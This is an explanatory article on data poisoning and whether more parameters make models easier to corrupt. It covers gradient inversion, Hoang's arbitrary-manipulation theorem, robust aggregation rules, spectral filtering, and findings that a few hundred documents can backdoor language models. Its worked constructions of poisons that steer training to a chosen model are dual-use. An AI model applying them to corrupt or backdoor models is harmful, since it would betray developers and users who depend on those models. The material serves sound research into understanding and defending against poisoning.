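# Model size and data poisoning: whether more parameters make a model easier or harder to corrupt

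## What is data poisoning, and where does model size come in?

Data poisoning corrupts a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker adds misleading examples to the training set or alters existing ones, and the resulting model behaves differently from one trained only on genuine data. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), the earliest known attack took place in 2006 and targeted software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Later cases occurred outside the laboratory. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after Twitter users corrupted it in less than a day of conversation.

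Both systems kept learning from whatever users sent them. Today's large models learn mostly from public web pages, which almost anyone can publish, as the UK's AI Security Institute notes in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), about 60 US dollars is enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of some 400 million captioned images.

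Models have grown to billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Whether this growth makes them easier or harder to corrupt depends on what the attacker wants, how the training procedure combines examples, and whether the amount of genuine data grows with the model.

### How training works

Linear regression is the simplest setting in which the problem appears. Each training example consists of a feature vector x, a list of D numbers, and a label y, the number to predict. The model is a vector α of D parameters, and its prediction is the product α·x. Training looks for the α that makes the average squared error over all N examples as small as possible:

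$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\tfrac12(\alpha\cdot x_n-y_n)^2.$$

The usual method is gradient descent. The computer calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way. It repeats this until the gradient is zero. Example n contributes (α·x_n − y_n)x_n to the gradient, which is the model's current error on that example multiplied by the example's feature vector. Each example can therefore move the parameters only along its own feature vector, and it moves them further when the error is larger. Neural networks are also trained by gradient descent, but their predictions depend on the parameters in a more complicated way.

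In a training set of two examples with a single feature, x = 1 has label 2 and x = 2 has label 4. The slope α = 2 fits both, so both errors are zero and training stops.

Suppose H of the N examples are honest and P are poisoned, with N = H + P. The honest labels follow the pattern the designer wants the model to learn, and the attacker picks the poisoned examples. The poison rate is ε = P/N. Nothing in the data marks which examples are poisoned.

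### What attackers want and what they control

In untargeted poisoning, which NIST calls an availability attack, the attacker wants the model to perform badly overall. The victim can usually detect this because accuracy on ordinary test data drops.

A more ambitious attacker wants training to end at a particular model. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes the difference geometrically. The untargeted attacker tries to turn each training step away from the honest gradient, while the attacker with a target model tries to turn it towards a chosen parameter vector. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) studies the extreme case, which it calls arbitrary model manipulation, where poisoners can make any model they like a stationary point. The gradient is zero at a stationary point, so training that reaches it stays there.

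A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, the trigger. In the first published example, from 2017, the trigger was a small patch added to some training images, whose labels the researchers changed to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. Accuracy on ordinary inputs can stay high throughout, so a larger model could lose less accuracy to poison and still pick up a backdoor more readily. (NIST also lists attacks that change the prediction on a few chosen inputs without any trigger.)

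Attackers also differ in what they control. Some control only labels, like a dishonest worker who tags images supplied by someone else. Others write whole examples, both features and labels, and in "clean-label" attacks the attacker controls only the features. In the gradient formula, the features set the direction of an example's push, and the label changes only the error, the number in brackets. An attacker limited to labels can therefore strengthen, weaken or reverse the push but cannot turn it in a new direction.

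Experiments also find that attackers do less damage when they change only the labels. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) tested attacks on training data that a defender had filtered for outliers, and found label flipping much less effective than attacks that also shaped the features. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi still degraded image classifiers, or made their training unstable, by changing only 5% of the labels. Their attack was untargeted, and the attacker saw the model at every round and chose anew which labels to flip. The training rule was the plain average of gradients.

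### Why designers want more parameters

The aspect ratio κ is the number of parameters, D, divided by the number of training points, N. A linear model is underparameterised when κ is below 1, where it generally cannot fit every training point exactly, and overparameterised when κ is above 1, where it usually can. The interpolation threshold is the size at which a model first fits all its training data.

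In experiments, test error first falls as a model gets larger, then climbs to a peak near the interpolation threshold, and then falls again, as the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes. This pattern is called double descent. Classical statistics had warned that a model large enough to fit all its training data would also fit the noise and make more errors on new data, but the second fall gave designers a reason to build models well past the threshold.

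Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, explains the peak with plain linear regression on honest but noisy data. At D = N exactly one parameter vector fits every point, and it generally has to be very large to match the noise. When D is far above N, many vectors fit, and gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the smallest of them. For a true parameter vector β of length 1 and noise of variance σ², the error beyond the unavoidable noise is approximately

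$$1-\frac{N}{D}+\sigma^2\frac{N}{D-N}\;\;(N<D),\qquad \sigma^2\frac{D}{N-D}\;\;(N>D).$$

With D = 1,000 and σ = 0.1, these formulas give an error of 0.19 for 900 training points, about 1.0 for 990, and 0.01 for 2,000. Going from 900 to 990 points raises the error about fivefold, even if the added points are unpoisoned, because it brings the model close to the threshold. False labels enter this calculation the same way noise does, so a model near the threshold is also more vulnerable to them.

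Double descent is a weaker argument for larger models than its fame suggests. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that it does not mean larger models always generalise better. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that the peak should disappear under proper regularisation (the usual measures that discourage extreme fits), and that it is generally absent from studies of how language models improve with scale. Many language models are not overparameterised anyway. A simpler reason for their developers to want larger models is that error on clean text falls predictably as parameters, data and computing power increase.

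### Two opposed intuitions

Adding a single false point, x = 1 with label −10, to the two honest ones makes the model predict 0 for every input. The best slope falls from 2 to 0, since (1·2 + 2·4 − 1·10)/(1² + 2² + 1²) = 0.

Suppose every example also has a second feature, equal to 0 on the honest points and 1 on the false one, and the model has a second parameter to match. The parameters (2, −12) then fit all three points exactly. On any input whose second feature is 0, the predictions are the same as before the attack. The second parameter fits the false point, so the first doesn't have to change. This is the argument that larger models are harder to corrupt.

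The example also shows how an extra parameter can make a model easier to corrupt. Anyone who can switch the second feature to 1 when the model is in use lowers its prediction by 12, so the larger model now has a backdoor. The protection also depends on which false point the attacker chooses. A false point with x = 1, label −10 and second feature 0 directly contradicts the honest data, and the extra parameter doesn't reduce the conflict. Each new feature also gives an attacker another value to set. Hoang calls the space that poisoners can exploit the attack surface. In Hoang's account, they attack with P vectors of dimension D, and reducing the dimension to some smaller d leaves them less room.

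Some evidence supports the optimistic view when no attacker is involved. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) shows that a very flexible model can fit noisy labels perfectly and still predict reasonably well, provided that it favours simple solutions among those that fit. But on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, a model that fitted every training label lost accuracy steadily as the number of altered labels grew, even though no attacker had picked those labels to do the most harm.

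The pessimistic view also needs qualifying, because D can overstate the attacker's freedom. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) observe that a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable values (32 × 32 × 3), far fewer than a typical network has parameters, so a poisoned image cannot produce every conceivable gradient. Even so, their untargeted attack reduced neural networks to random-guess accuracy with as little as 1% poison, when the attacker could recalculate the images at each training step.

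### Three ways for a model to grow

"Bigger" is ambiguous because experimenters who enlarge a model can treat the data in different ways. The table uses the example of a model that grows from 1,000 to 10,000 parameters.

| | D | H | P | κ | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 1.0% |
| All data fixed | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.0% |
| Honest and poisoned data grow in step | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 1.0% |
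| Honest data grow, number of poisons fixed | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.1% |

Holding the data fixed isolates the effect of size, but moves this particular model to the edge of the interpolation threshold, where even non-malicious noise does great harm. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, held the data fixed for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Increasing the model, the data and the number of poisons together keeps both ratios constant but gives the attacker ten times as many poisons. Anthropic considers that unrealistic for the initial training of language models, because training data grow with model size and a constant percentage would soon require more poisoned text than would ever exist. Its own joint experiments fixed the number of poisons instead. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a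 Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that 250 documents could backdoor either the smallest model, with 600 million parameters, or the largest, with 13 billion, which was trained on over 20 times as much data.

The choice can change both the amount of harm and how it scales with the poison rate, ε. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses untargeted poisoning of a regularised linear regression that cuts off extreme values. The data are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a certain random quantity exceeding t falls off as t^(−q), so a small q means frequent extremes. If κ stays fixed while the poison rate shrinks, the harm is proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)). If honest data first become plentiful relative to parameters, it is proportional to ε^(2−2/q). For q = 4 the exponents are 2/3 and 3/2, so halving the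 poison rate removes about 37% of the harm in the first case and 65% in the second.

### One point against an undefended model

Without any defence, model size hardly matters, because one unconstrained poisoned point is enough to corrupt a model of any size D. The argument relies on gradient inversion, which means constructing a data point that produces a desired gradient.

Let α be the model that the attacker wants, and let S be the sum of the honest gradients at α, that is, the sum of (α·x_h − y_h)x_h over the H honest points. The attacker needs a point whose gradient is −S. Choose

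$$x=-S,\qquad y=\alpha\cdot x-1.$$

The error α·x − y is then 1, and the gradient is 1·x = −S. The total gradient at α is S − S = 0. Squared error is convex, meaning that its graph has a single valley, so a point with zero gradient is a minimum, and α minimises the loss on the poisoned data. If the honest points determine a unique fit, which requires H ≥ D, gradient descent with suitably small steps ends exactly at α. Otherwise α is one of several minima. Hoang proves the same result for logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no labels. (His printed proof cancels the average honest gradient where it should cancel the sum, a slip of a factor H that does not affect the conclusion.)

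In the example with two honest points, an attacker might want a slope of −3. At α = −3, the honest gradients are (−3 − 2)·1 = −5 and (−6 − 4)·2 = −20, for a total of −25. A poisoned point at x = 25 with label −3·25 − 1 = −76 has a gradient of +25, which cancels that total. Least squares on all three points then gives a slope of (2 + 8 − 1,900)/(1 + 4 + 625) = −3.

A feature value of 25 looks suspicious among values of 1 and 2, but a point with x = 1 and label −28 produces the same slope. In one dimension, an attacker only needs an unlimited label, because the slope can only go up or down. In higher dimensions, the point's features determine the direction in which the weights move. Limits on both features and labels, such as pixel values between 0 and 255 and a fixed list of classes, stop a single point from outweighing a large clean dataset.

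### Rules that replace the average

Averaging gradients makes training vulnerable to corruption. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no update rule that combines gradients linearly, as an average does, can tolerate even one arbitrary gradient. They studied computers that train a model jointly, some of which may malfunction or send deliberately false gradients. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, showed that data poisoning can reproduce any attack on the gradients in a broad class of systems where many participants train personalised models together. Defences designed for faulty machines are therefore relevant to poisoning too. These defences, called robust aggregation rules, take the N gradients z₁, …, z_N and return a result that is harder to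 corrupt than their mean.

The **geometric median** is the vector with the smallest total distance to all the gradients:

$$\operatorname{GeoMed}(z_1,\dots,z_N)=\arg\min_{g}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\|g-z_n\|_2.$$

In one dimension, the geometric median is the ordinary median. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) was an early paper to use it in gradient descent, applying it to group averages.

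The **clipped mean** shortens every gradient longer than a limit Δ to length Δ, and then averages:

$$\operatorname{ClipMean}_\Delta(z_1,\dots,z_N)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\min\left\{1,\frac{\Delta}{\|z_n\|_2}\right\}z_n.$$

In each of the D coordinates, the **coordinate-wise trimmed mean** discards the b largest and b smallest values and averages the remaining N − 2b. The related coordinate-wise median keeps only the middle value.

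The poisoned point x = 25, y = −76 shows the difference. At the correct slope of 2, the honest gradients are both 0 and the poisoned one is (50 + 76)·25 = 3,150. The mean is 1,050, a large push away from the correct slope. The geometric median and the trimmed mean with b = 1 are both 0, and the clipped mean with Δ = 1 is 1/3. Training with the median or the trimmed mean ends at the correct slope. Training with the clipped mean ends at 1.8, which is much closer to 2 than the attacker's slope of −3.

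Three points and one parameter are an easy test for trimming. With many parameters, the values that survive can come from different examples in different coordinates, because the rule trims each coordinate separately and doesn't assess the gradient as a whole. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) proved that trimmed-mean descent achieves the best possible error rate, up to logarithmic factors, in the number of machines and data points. However, *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) describes the dependence of both coordinate-wise rules on the dimension as suboptimal, though they still perform well when the dimension is low.

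The geometric median and the clipped mean treat each gradient as a whole and limit the influence of its length, but whoever wrote the example still controls its direction. As long as honest points outnumber poisoned ones, neither rule lets an attacker dictate an arbitrary gradient. Hoang proves, however, that for large enough D the attacker can still dictate the finished model.

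## Why might extra parameters favour the poisoner?

An attacker can dictate the finished model without dictating every gradient. They only have to make the gradient zero at the model they want, and Hoang shows that this is easy in high dimension because the honest gradients nearly cancel one another.

### The theorem

Hoang considers linear and logistic regression trained by gradient descent on all N points at once. The attacker writes whole examples, features and labels, and wants training to stop at a model α of the attacker's choice. The theorem has five conditions:

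- The honest feature vectors are independent draws from an isotropic distribution, meaning one that favours no direction, such as a Gaussian with independent coordinates of equal variance.
- The training rule replaces the average gradient with the geometric median or with the clipped mean, for any clipping limit Δ.
- D ≥ 1024.
- H ≥ 6272 D ln D.
- D ≥ 169H²/P².

Under these conditions, for any target α fixed in advance, the probability that some set of P poisoned points makes α a stationary point is at least 1 − 2/D over the draw of the honest data. Even at the minimum size, D = 1024, the chance of failure is below 0.2%. The guarantee does not cover every possible target at once.

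The last condition is easier to read as P ≥ 13H/√D. With D = 1024 parameters, the attacker needs 41 poisons for every 100 honest points, but with 1.7 million parameters, one per 100 is enough. The condition depends on H and P only through their ratio, so collecting more data doesn't help the designer if the poison rate stays the same.

Cleaner labels don't help either. Hoang notes that the result doesn't depend on the labels honest people gave their data, because it uses only the directions of their feature vectors.

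### How the proof works

The proof begins with a test for whether the attacker can succeed. Let g_h be the gradient of honest example h at the target α, and divide it by its own length to get a unit vector. Zero is a geometric median of a set of gradients exactly when their unit vectors can sum to zero. A gradient that is itself zero has no direction, and the rule lets it count as any vector of length up to 1. P poisons with zero gradient can therefore cancel any honest sum of length up to P, and the attacker can make α stationary if and only if

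$$\Big\|\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{g_h}{\|g_h\|_2}\Big\|_2\le P.$$

If a model has a single parameter, and five honest gradients are positive and two are negative, a poisoner can make the median zero by adding four zeros. This works however large the honest gradients are.

With P poisons, an attacker can cancel the honest gradients in the clipped mean if the clipped honest gradients sum to a vector no longer than PΔ. The attacker gives every poison the same gradient, equal to minus that sum divided by P.

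The average honest unit vector is short because each honest gradient lies along its example's feature vector, which points in a random direction. A random direction in D dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, with a typical component of only about 1/√D along it. If D = 10,000, an honest example's unit vector typically has a component of about 0.01 along the direction between α and the true model β, and the rest of it lies in directions unrelated to the error. Hoang proves that the average has length at most 12/√D.

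The actual sum of H unit vectors differs by chance from H times their average, so Hoang's proof then bounds the difference along each of the D coordinates and combines the bounds. With probability at least 1 − 2/D, the difference is at most 56√(2H ln D).

Adding the two parts gives

$$\Big\|\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{g_h}{\|g_h\|_2}\Big\|_2\le 56\sqrt{2H\ln D}+\frac{12H}{\sqrt D}.$$

If H ≥ 6272 D ln D, the first term is at most H/√D, so the total is at most 13H/√D. This bound is at most P when D ≥ 169H²/P².

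Extra dimensions help the attacker, who can choose the direction of each poison. A poison can point entirely along the direction the attacker cares about, while a random honest example has a component of only about 1/√D along it, where D is the number of dimensions. Hoang concludes that each poison can be about √D times as misleading as an honest example is informative, and suspects that other reasonable aggregation rules have the same weakness.

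Statisticians had found a similar weakness long before. They measure robustness by the breakdown point, the smallest share of contaminated data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. In *Min-Max Bias Robust Regression*, Martin, Yohai and Zamar (1989) studied a family of regression estimates that limit the influence of each data point. The estimate with the smallest worst-case bias, by their measure, uses only the sign of each error, much as the unit vectors above do. Its breakdown point falls to zero as the number of features increases.

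### A gap for logistic regression

Hoang's proof relies on gradient inversion, which always works for linear regression but not for logistic regression. The logistic regression gradient is (σ(α·x) − y)x, where σ is the S-shaped function that turns a score into a probability and y is 0 or 1, and no example can produce certain gradients. With one feature and α = 1, the expression never falls below about −0.28, so no example has a gradient of −10. The earlier claim that a single unconstrained point can take over either model therefore holds for linear regression but not for logistic regression in general.

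The theorem still holds for logistic regression with the geometric median, because the poisoner only needs examples with zero gradient, and a blank example (x = 0) is one. The theorem can fail with the clipped mean. If the clipping threshold Δ is too large to shorten any honest gradient and the target is the reverse of the true model, a minority of poisons can't produce enough gradient to cancel the honest ones.

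Enough blank examples will ruin a model, but they won't steer it towards one the poisoner has chosen. Their gradient is zero at every model, not just at α, so training stays wherever it starts.

### How many parameters is too many?

Hoang illustrates the theorem with H/P = 100, or roughly 1% poison. The limit is then 169 × 100² = 1.69 million parameters, and he concludes that linear models with millions of parameters and web-crawled training data are highly insecure. But the theorem also requires H ≥ 6272 D ln D, which at this size is about 1.5 × 10¹¹ honest points, or 90,000 per parameter, giving an aspect ratio κ of around 0.00001. As stated, the theorem therefore applies only to models with very few parameters relative to their data.

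The requirement comes from the method of proof. More honest data make the random part of the honest sum small relative to the systematic part, which simplifies the final formula, but they don't make the attack easier. Hoang remarks separately that the result extends to smaller H if P ≥ 728√(H ln D). The factor 728 is 13 × 56 and leaves out a √2. The bounds in the proof give about 1,030.

With either constant, the remark is too weak to be useful for moderate datasets. If H and D are both one million, it requires 2.7 million poisons, more than the number of honest points. If both are one billion, it requires about 105 million (or 148 million with the corrected constant). But apart from the logarithm, the required number grows only with the square root of H, so the poisoned share needed shrinks as the dataset grows.

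A sharper estimate is possible for linear regression with the geometric median and noise-free honest labels. It is a calculation made here, not one of Hoang's results, and it gives a typical value where he proves a guarantee. For large D, the average honest unit vector has length √(2/(πD)), or about 0.8/√D, which is much smaller than Hoang's bound of 12/√D. The squared length of the sum contains H products of a unit vector with itself, each equal to 1, and H(H − 1) products of two different vectors, each averaging 2/(πD). So the attacker can make α stationary when

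$$P^2\gtrsim H+\frac{2H^2}{\pi D}.$$

With H = 1,000,000 and P = 10,000, the condition holds once D reaches about 6,400, compared with Hoang's 1.69 million. Chance matters little at this size, because the length of the honest sum varies by only about 8 around its typical value of 10,000 from one honest dataset to another.

The formula doesn't include the distance between α and the true model. An absurd target is no harder for the attacker to reach than a plausible one, because the geometric median ignores the length of every gradient, honest or poisoned. Even enormous errors at α don't give honest examples more influence.

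As D grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the attacker needs about √H poisons. This is because random directions in a very high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to one another, and H perpendicular unit vectors add up to a vector of length √H. For a million honest points, that is 1,000 poisons, or 0.1%. With a billion parameters and a billion honest points, the estimate is about 40,000.

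The formula also shows that much depends on how the model grows. The table applies the formula to the earlier example of a model that grows from 1,000 to 10,000 parameters.

| | D | H | Poisons available | Poisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 | about 270 |
| All data fixed | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | about 130 |
| Honest and poisoned data grow in step | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | about 860 |
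| Honest data grow, number of poisons fixed | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 | about 860 |

With all data fixed, enlarging the model further lowers the number of poisons needed towards 100, but never below it. If honest data grow in proportion to D, the number needed rises as √D. An attacker with a fixed number of poisons then falls further short as the model grows, while one who poisons a fixed share of the data eventually succeeds.

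This assumes isotropic features, which real data rarely have. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so images vary much more in some directions than in others. If all the honest feature vectors lay in a 50-dimensional subspace and were isotropic within it, the average of the honest unit vectors would have a length of about 0.8/√50, or 0.11, whatever the value of D. The attacker would need about 11 poisons per 100 honest points whether the model had a thousand parameters or a billion. The relevant dimension is the number of directions over which the honest gradients spread, and adding parameters raises it only if the new features vary in new directions.

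### Does training end at the attacker's model?

A stationary point need not attract training, just as a ball balanced on top of a hill is stationary but rolls away if nudged. Hoang's theorem doesn't show that gradient descent would reach α from an ordinary starting point, or that it would return to α after a small disturbance.

The doubt is most serious for the simplest attack on the geometric median. For linear regression, Hoang suggests drawing the poisons' features from the same Gaussian as the honest ones and giving each poison the label α·x. Every poison then has zero error at α, and so zero gradient. The attacker doesn't need to see the honest data, and the poisons can't be identified from their features. Looking for points that the finished model fits badly wouldn't help either, because at α the poisons fit perfectly and the honest points don't. Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008),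 in *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods*, describe the same effect in ordinary data analysis, where the most harmful outliers can distort a fit so much that it matches them well.

But suppose the model is slightly away from α, towards the true model β. The poisons' gradients are no longer zero, so we can't treat them as vectors in any direction we like. Each now lies along its own random feature vector, and their unit vectors add up to a pull of only about 0.8P/√D back towards α. The honest examples pull towards β with about 0.8H/√D. For H = 1,000,000, P = 10,000 and D = 10,000, the poisons' pull is about 80 and the honest examples' pull is about 8,000.

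The factor √D cancels in this comparison, so the honest side wins locally if H is greater than P, whatever the model's size. Extra parameters therefore give this attacker no additional power to steer. Close to α, the geometric median is still small because the poisons' gradients cluster around zero, so training would move away from α, though slowly at first.

This also resolves an apparent inconsistency in Hoang's paper. He remarks that his argument relies on full control of the poisons' features, and that flipping labels should be about √D times less harmful in high dimension. Yet his simplest attack draws the features as an honest contributor would and chooses only the labels. The attack satisfies the theorem because the theorem requires only a stationary point, but the force it exerts on training is as weak as his remark about labels implies.

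Robust statistics has a similar distinction for M-estimators, which fit a model by minimising the sum of a function of the errors. Mizera and Müller explain that a single bad point can break a large class of them if contamination can change the features, but that these estimators can reach the highest possible breakdown point if the features are fixed.

An attacker who does control the features can pull the geometric median much harder. If all P poisons point in one direction, their unit vectors add up to a length of P, or 10,000 in the example, which is more than the honest examples' 8,000. For linear regression that starts from zero, the attacker can submit P copies of one example with features x = cα, for a small number c, and label α·x. At every model on the line from zero to α, each copy's gradient points along that line. If P is larger than the length of the honest sum and c is small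 enough, the geometric median equals the copies' shared gradient. Each step then moves the model straight towards α, where training ends.

This calculation also goes beyond Hoang's paper. It assumes that honest labels are noise-free and that the path doesn't pass close to β. The attacker must also know the starting point, because the copies have no effect on any other direction. Under those assumptions, the pessimistic intuition holds in its strong form: as D grows, the attacker needs fewer poisons to steer training, not just to create a stationary point.

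The attack is hard to hide because it uses ten thousand identical examples, and deleting duplicates would defeat it. Hoang doesn't analyse how far an attacker could disguise aligned poisons while keeping most of their effect.

Farhadkhani and colleagues describe a related method, the counter-gradient attack, which lets one participant in joint training steer the shared model towards a target they choose. They prove that it works under fairly general assumptions and convert it into a data-poisoning attack that needs very few data points. The conversion depends on convexity and on the attack converging.

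For linear regression with the clipped mean, the stability problem largely disappears. Clipping the gradient of a squared error gives the gradient of the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression* (2024) gives the error at which each example's loss switches from quadratic to linear, which is Δ/‖x‖ in the notation used here. The Huber loss is convex, so a stationary point of the clipped training rule is a minimum. Gradient descent with suitably small steps ends at α, or at another model with an equally low Huber loss on the poisoned data.

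So the theorem is stronger for the clipped mean than for the geometric median, at least for linear regression. But the attack is more demanding. Poisons with zero gradient at α contribute nothing to a mean, so the random-feature attack doesn't work. The attacker has to compute the clipped honest sum, or estimate it well, and align every poison against it.

Hoang's experiments don't settle the stability question for either rule, because they use other aggregation rules and inject malicious gradients directly.

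### From linear models to neural networks

In a linear model, an honest gradient lies along a single random direction. In a neural network that predicts d numbers and is trained to minimise squared error, the gradient for a given input is a combination of d vectors, one for each output. Changing the label changes the combination, but the gradient stays within the d-dimensional subspace that those vectors span. For a classifier, Hoang uses the number of classes as d.

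If that subspace were isotropically random, the average honest unit vector would again be short. Hoang bounds its length by 1150√(d ln(1 + d)/D). A simpler argument gives √(d/D): a random d-dimensional subspace captures, on average, a share d/D of the squared length of any fixed vector. By either route the honest examples are more informative than in the linear case by a factor of about √d, and the danger zone moves to roughly

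$$D\gtrsim d\,\frac{H^2}{P^2}.$$

For a ten-class image classifier with H/P = 100, the simpler bound gives 100,000 parameters. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it gives a billion, if each next-token prediction counts as one example. Hoang concludes that in many highly adversarial settings, such as language processing, model sizes should not exceed the billions, however much training data is added. He presents this extension as informal, and several steps are missing.

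Gradient inversion is one way to turn a malicious gradient into poisoned data. Bouaziz and colleagues explain that, in a neural network, a gradient an attacker invents may not correspond to any possible data point, so they search for images whose gradients come as close to it as possible. These poisons were less effective overall than direct gradient attacks, but they worked even when training used a robust aggregation rule. The attack was untargeted, so it shows that imperfect inversion can do great damage, but not that an attacker can choose the final network.

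Under the geometric median, an attacker may not need to invert gradients. In a regression task, the attacker can run the target network on ordinary inputs and submit the network's outputs as labels. Those examples have zero error at the target, so their gradient there is also zero, as in the linear case. With fixed class labels, the gradient is only close to zero, and only when the target network is very confident.

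The assumption of isotropy is a harder problem. Hoang expects the subspaces to depend on the architecture and the training data, and so to be far from uniformly random. If honest gradients share a common direction, they add up instead of cancelling. Suppose the average of their unit vectors has length 0.05, however large the network is. The attacker then needs at least five poisons per 100 honest examples at any network size, so extra parameters no longer help. For this reason, Hoang expects arbitrary manipulation of neural networks, if it occurs, to begin at larger values of D than his formula gives.

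Stability is also harder to establish in a neural network, because a stationary point can be a saddle, which is a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others, so training can drift away from it. *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* (2020) shows that clipped gradients need not be the gradients of any single loss function, both in neural networks with common activation functions and in softmax regression, the multi-class version of logistic regression. *When Momentum Helps Polyak--Ruppert Averaging* (2026) gives the exact condition for such a function to exist. Where clipping is active, the gradient must be an eigenvector of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, meaning that multiplying by the matrix changes the gradient's length but not the line it lies on. Linear regression always meets this condition, because each example's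 loss curves only along its own feature vector. There is no general reason for a neural network to meet it, so the argument that a stationary point is a minimum no longer applies.

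## Would a better defence remove the effect of size?

A better defence would remove the effect of size for linear regression on plentiful, well-behaved data. The geometric median and the clipped mean share a weakness that grows with the number of parameters, and Hoang leaves open whether his result is specific to those two rules. Computer scientists have had efficient rules without this weakness since 2016, but the newer rules need a great deal of data and work well only if honest examples don't vary too much in any one direction.

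### Why simple rules err by √D

Each training step needs the average of the honest gradients, but a share ε of the gradients are poisoned. Suppose the honest ones scatter around their average like a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) explains why estimating each coordinate separately doesn't work. The poisoned gradients can shift the estimate by about ε in each of the D coordinates at once, and by Pythagoras's theorem these errors combine to about ε√D. If D = 10,000 and ε = 1%, an error of 0.01 per coordinate becomes a total error of 1.

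The geometric median has an error of the same size for a different reason. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, work out the error when all the poisons sit at one distant point. Each poison pulls the median towards that point with a force of 1. Each honest gradient also pulls with a force of 1, but in D dimensions it typically lies about √D from the average, almost entirely in directions perpendicular to the shift. Once the median has moved a distance t, only about t/√D of each honest gradient's pull acts against the shift. The forces balance when t is about ε√D.

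Clipping has the same problem. The limit Δ has to be about √D to leave honest gradients intact, and a poison of that length also passes intact. If all the poisons point the same way, they shift the mean by ε√D. A lower limit shortens the poisons but weakens the honest signal in the same proportion. Hoang's bound on the average clipped honest gradient is 12Δ/√D, and the poisons can contribute up to εΔ, so the ratio of the two doesn't depend on Δ. Deleting gradients that lie far from the rest doesn't help either, because a poison at distance √D is no farther out than an honest gradient.

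Lai and colleagues note that, for Gaussian data, unlimited computing time would bring the error down to about ε in any dimension. The Tukey median, another generalisation of the ordinary median, achieves this, but the best known algorithms for computing it take time exponential in D. In 2016 the two groups independently published polynomial-time methods that lose little accuracy.

### How spectral filtering works

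Both methods exploit the fact that a minority of poisons can't shift an average far without also increasing the variance. Let μ_H and μ_P be the averages of the honest and poisoned gradients, and let Σ_P be the covariance matrix of the poisons, which records how much they vary in each direction. The covariance matrix of all the gradients together is

$$\Sigma=(1-\varepsilon)I+\varepsilon\Sigma_P+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(\mu_P-\mu_H)(\mu_P-\mu_H)^{\top}.$$

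The poisons shift the overall average by s = ε‖μ_P − μ_H‖, so the last term of the formula adds s²(1 − ε)/ε to the variance in the direction of the shift. A smaller share of poisons has to be farther from μ_H to produce the same shift, and the added variance grows with the square of that distance.

Suppose again that D = 10,000 and ε = 1%, and that every poison is at the same point, 100 away from the honest average. The honest gradients are also about 100 away from it, so distance alone can't distinguish them from the poisons. The poisons shift the average by only 1, but they raise the variance along the direction of the shift from 1 to about 100. Along that direction, the poisons are 100 from the honest average, while nearly all the honest gradients are within 3 of it.

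The defender doesn't know the line in advance. The top eigenvector of the covariance matrix gives the direction of greatest variance, and its eigenvalue is the variance in that direction. The filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues works as follows:

1. Delete any gradient that is absurdly far from the others.
2. Compute the average, the covariance matrix and the direction in which the variance differs most from 1.
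3. If the difference is no more than a constant times ε log(1/ε), return the average and stop.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each gradient lies from the average in that direction. Find a distance beyond which there are many more gradients than a Gaussian would produce, delete them, and go back to step 2.

Each pass of the filter deletes more poisons than honest gradients. When the filter stops, the variance added by the remaining poisons, s²/ε, is at most about ε log(1/ε), so the shift s is at most about ε√log(1/ε). For 1% poison that is about 0.02, ignoring constants, whether the model has a thousand parameters or a billion. The proof assumes Gaussian honest data with a known covariance matrix, and it needs roughly D/ε² points.

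The top eigenvector doesn't always point along the shift. Lai and colleagues describe an attacker who places a tenth of the poisons along one line, far out on both sides of the average. These decoys raise the variance along that line without moving the average, while the other poisons move the average in a perpendicular direction. The filter deletes the decoys and recomputes the top eigenvector.

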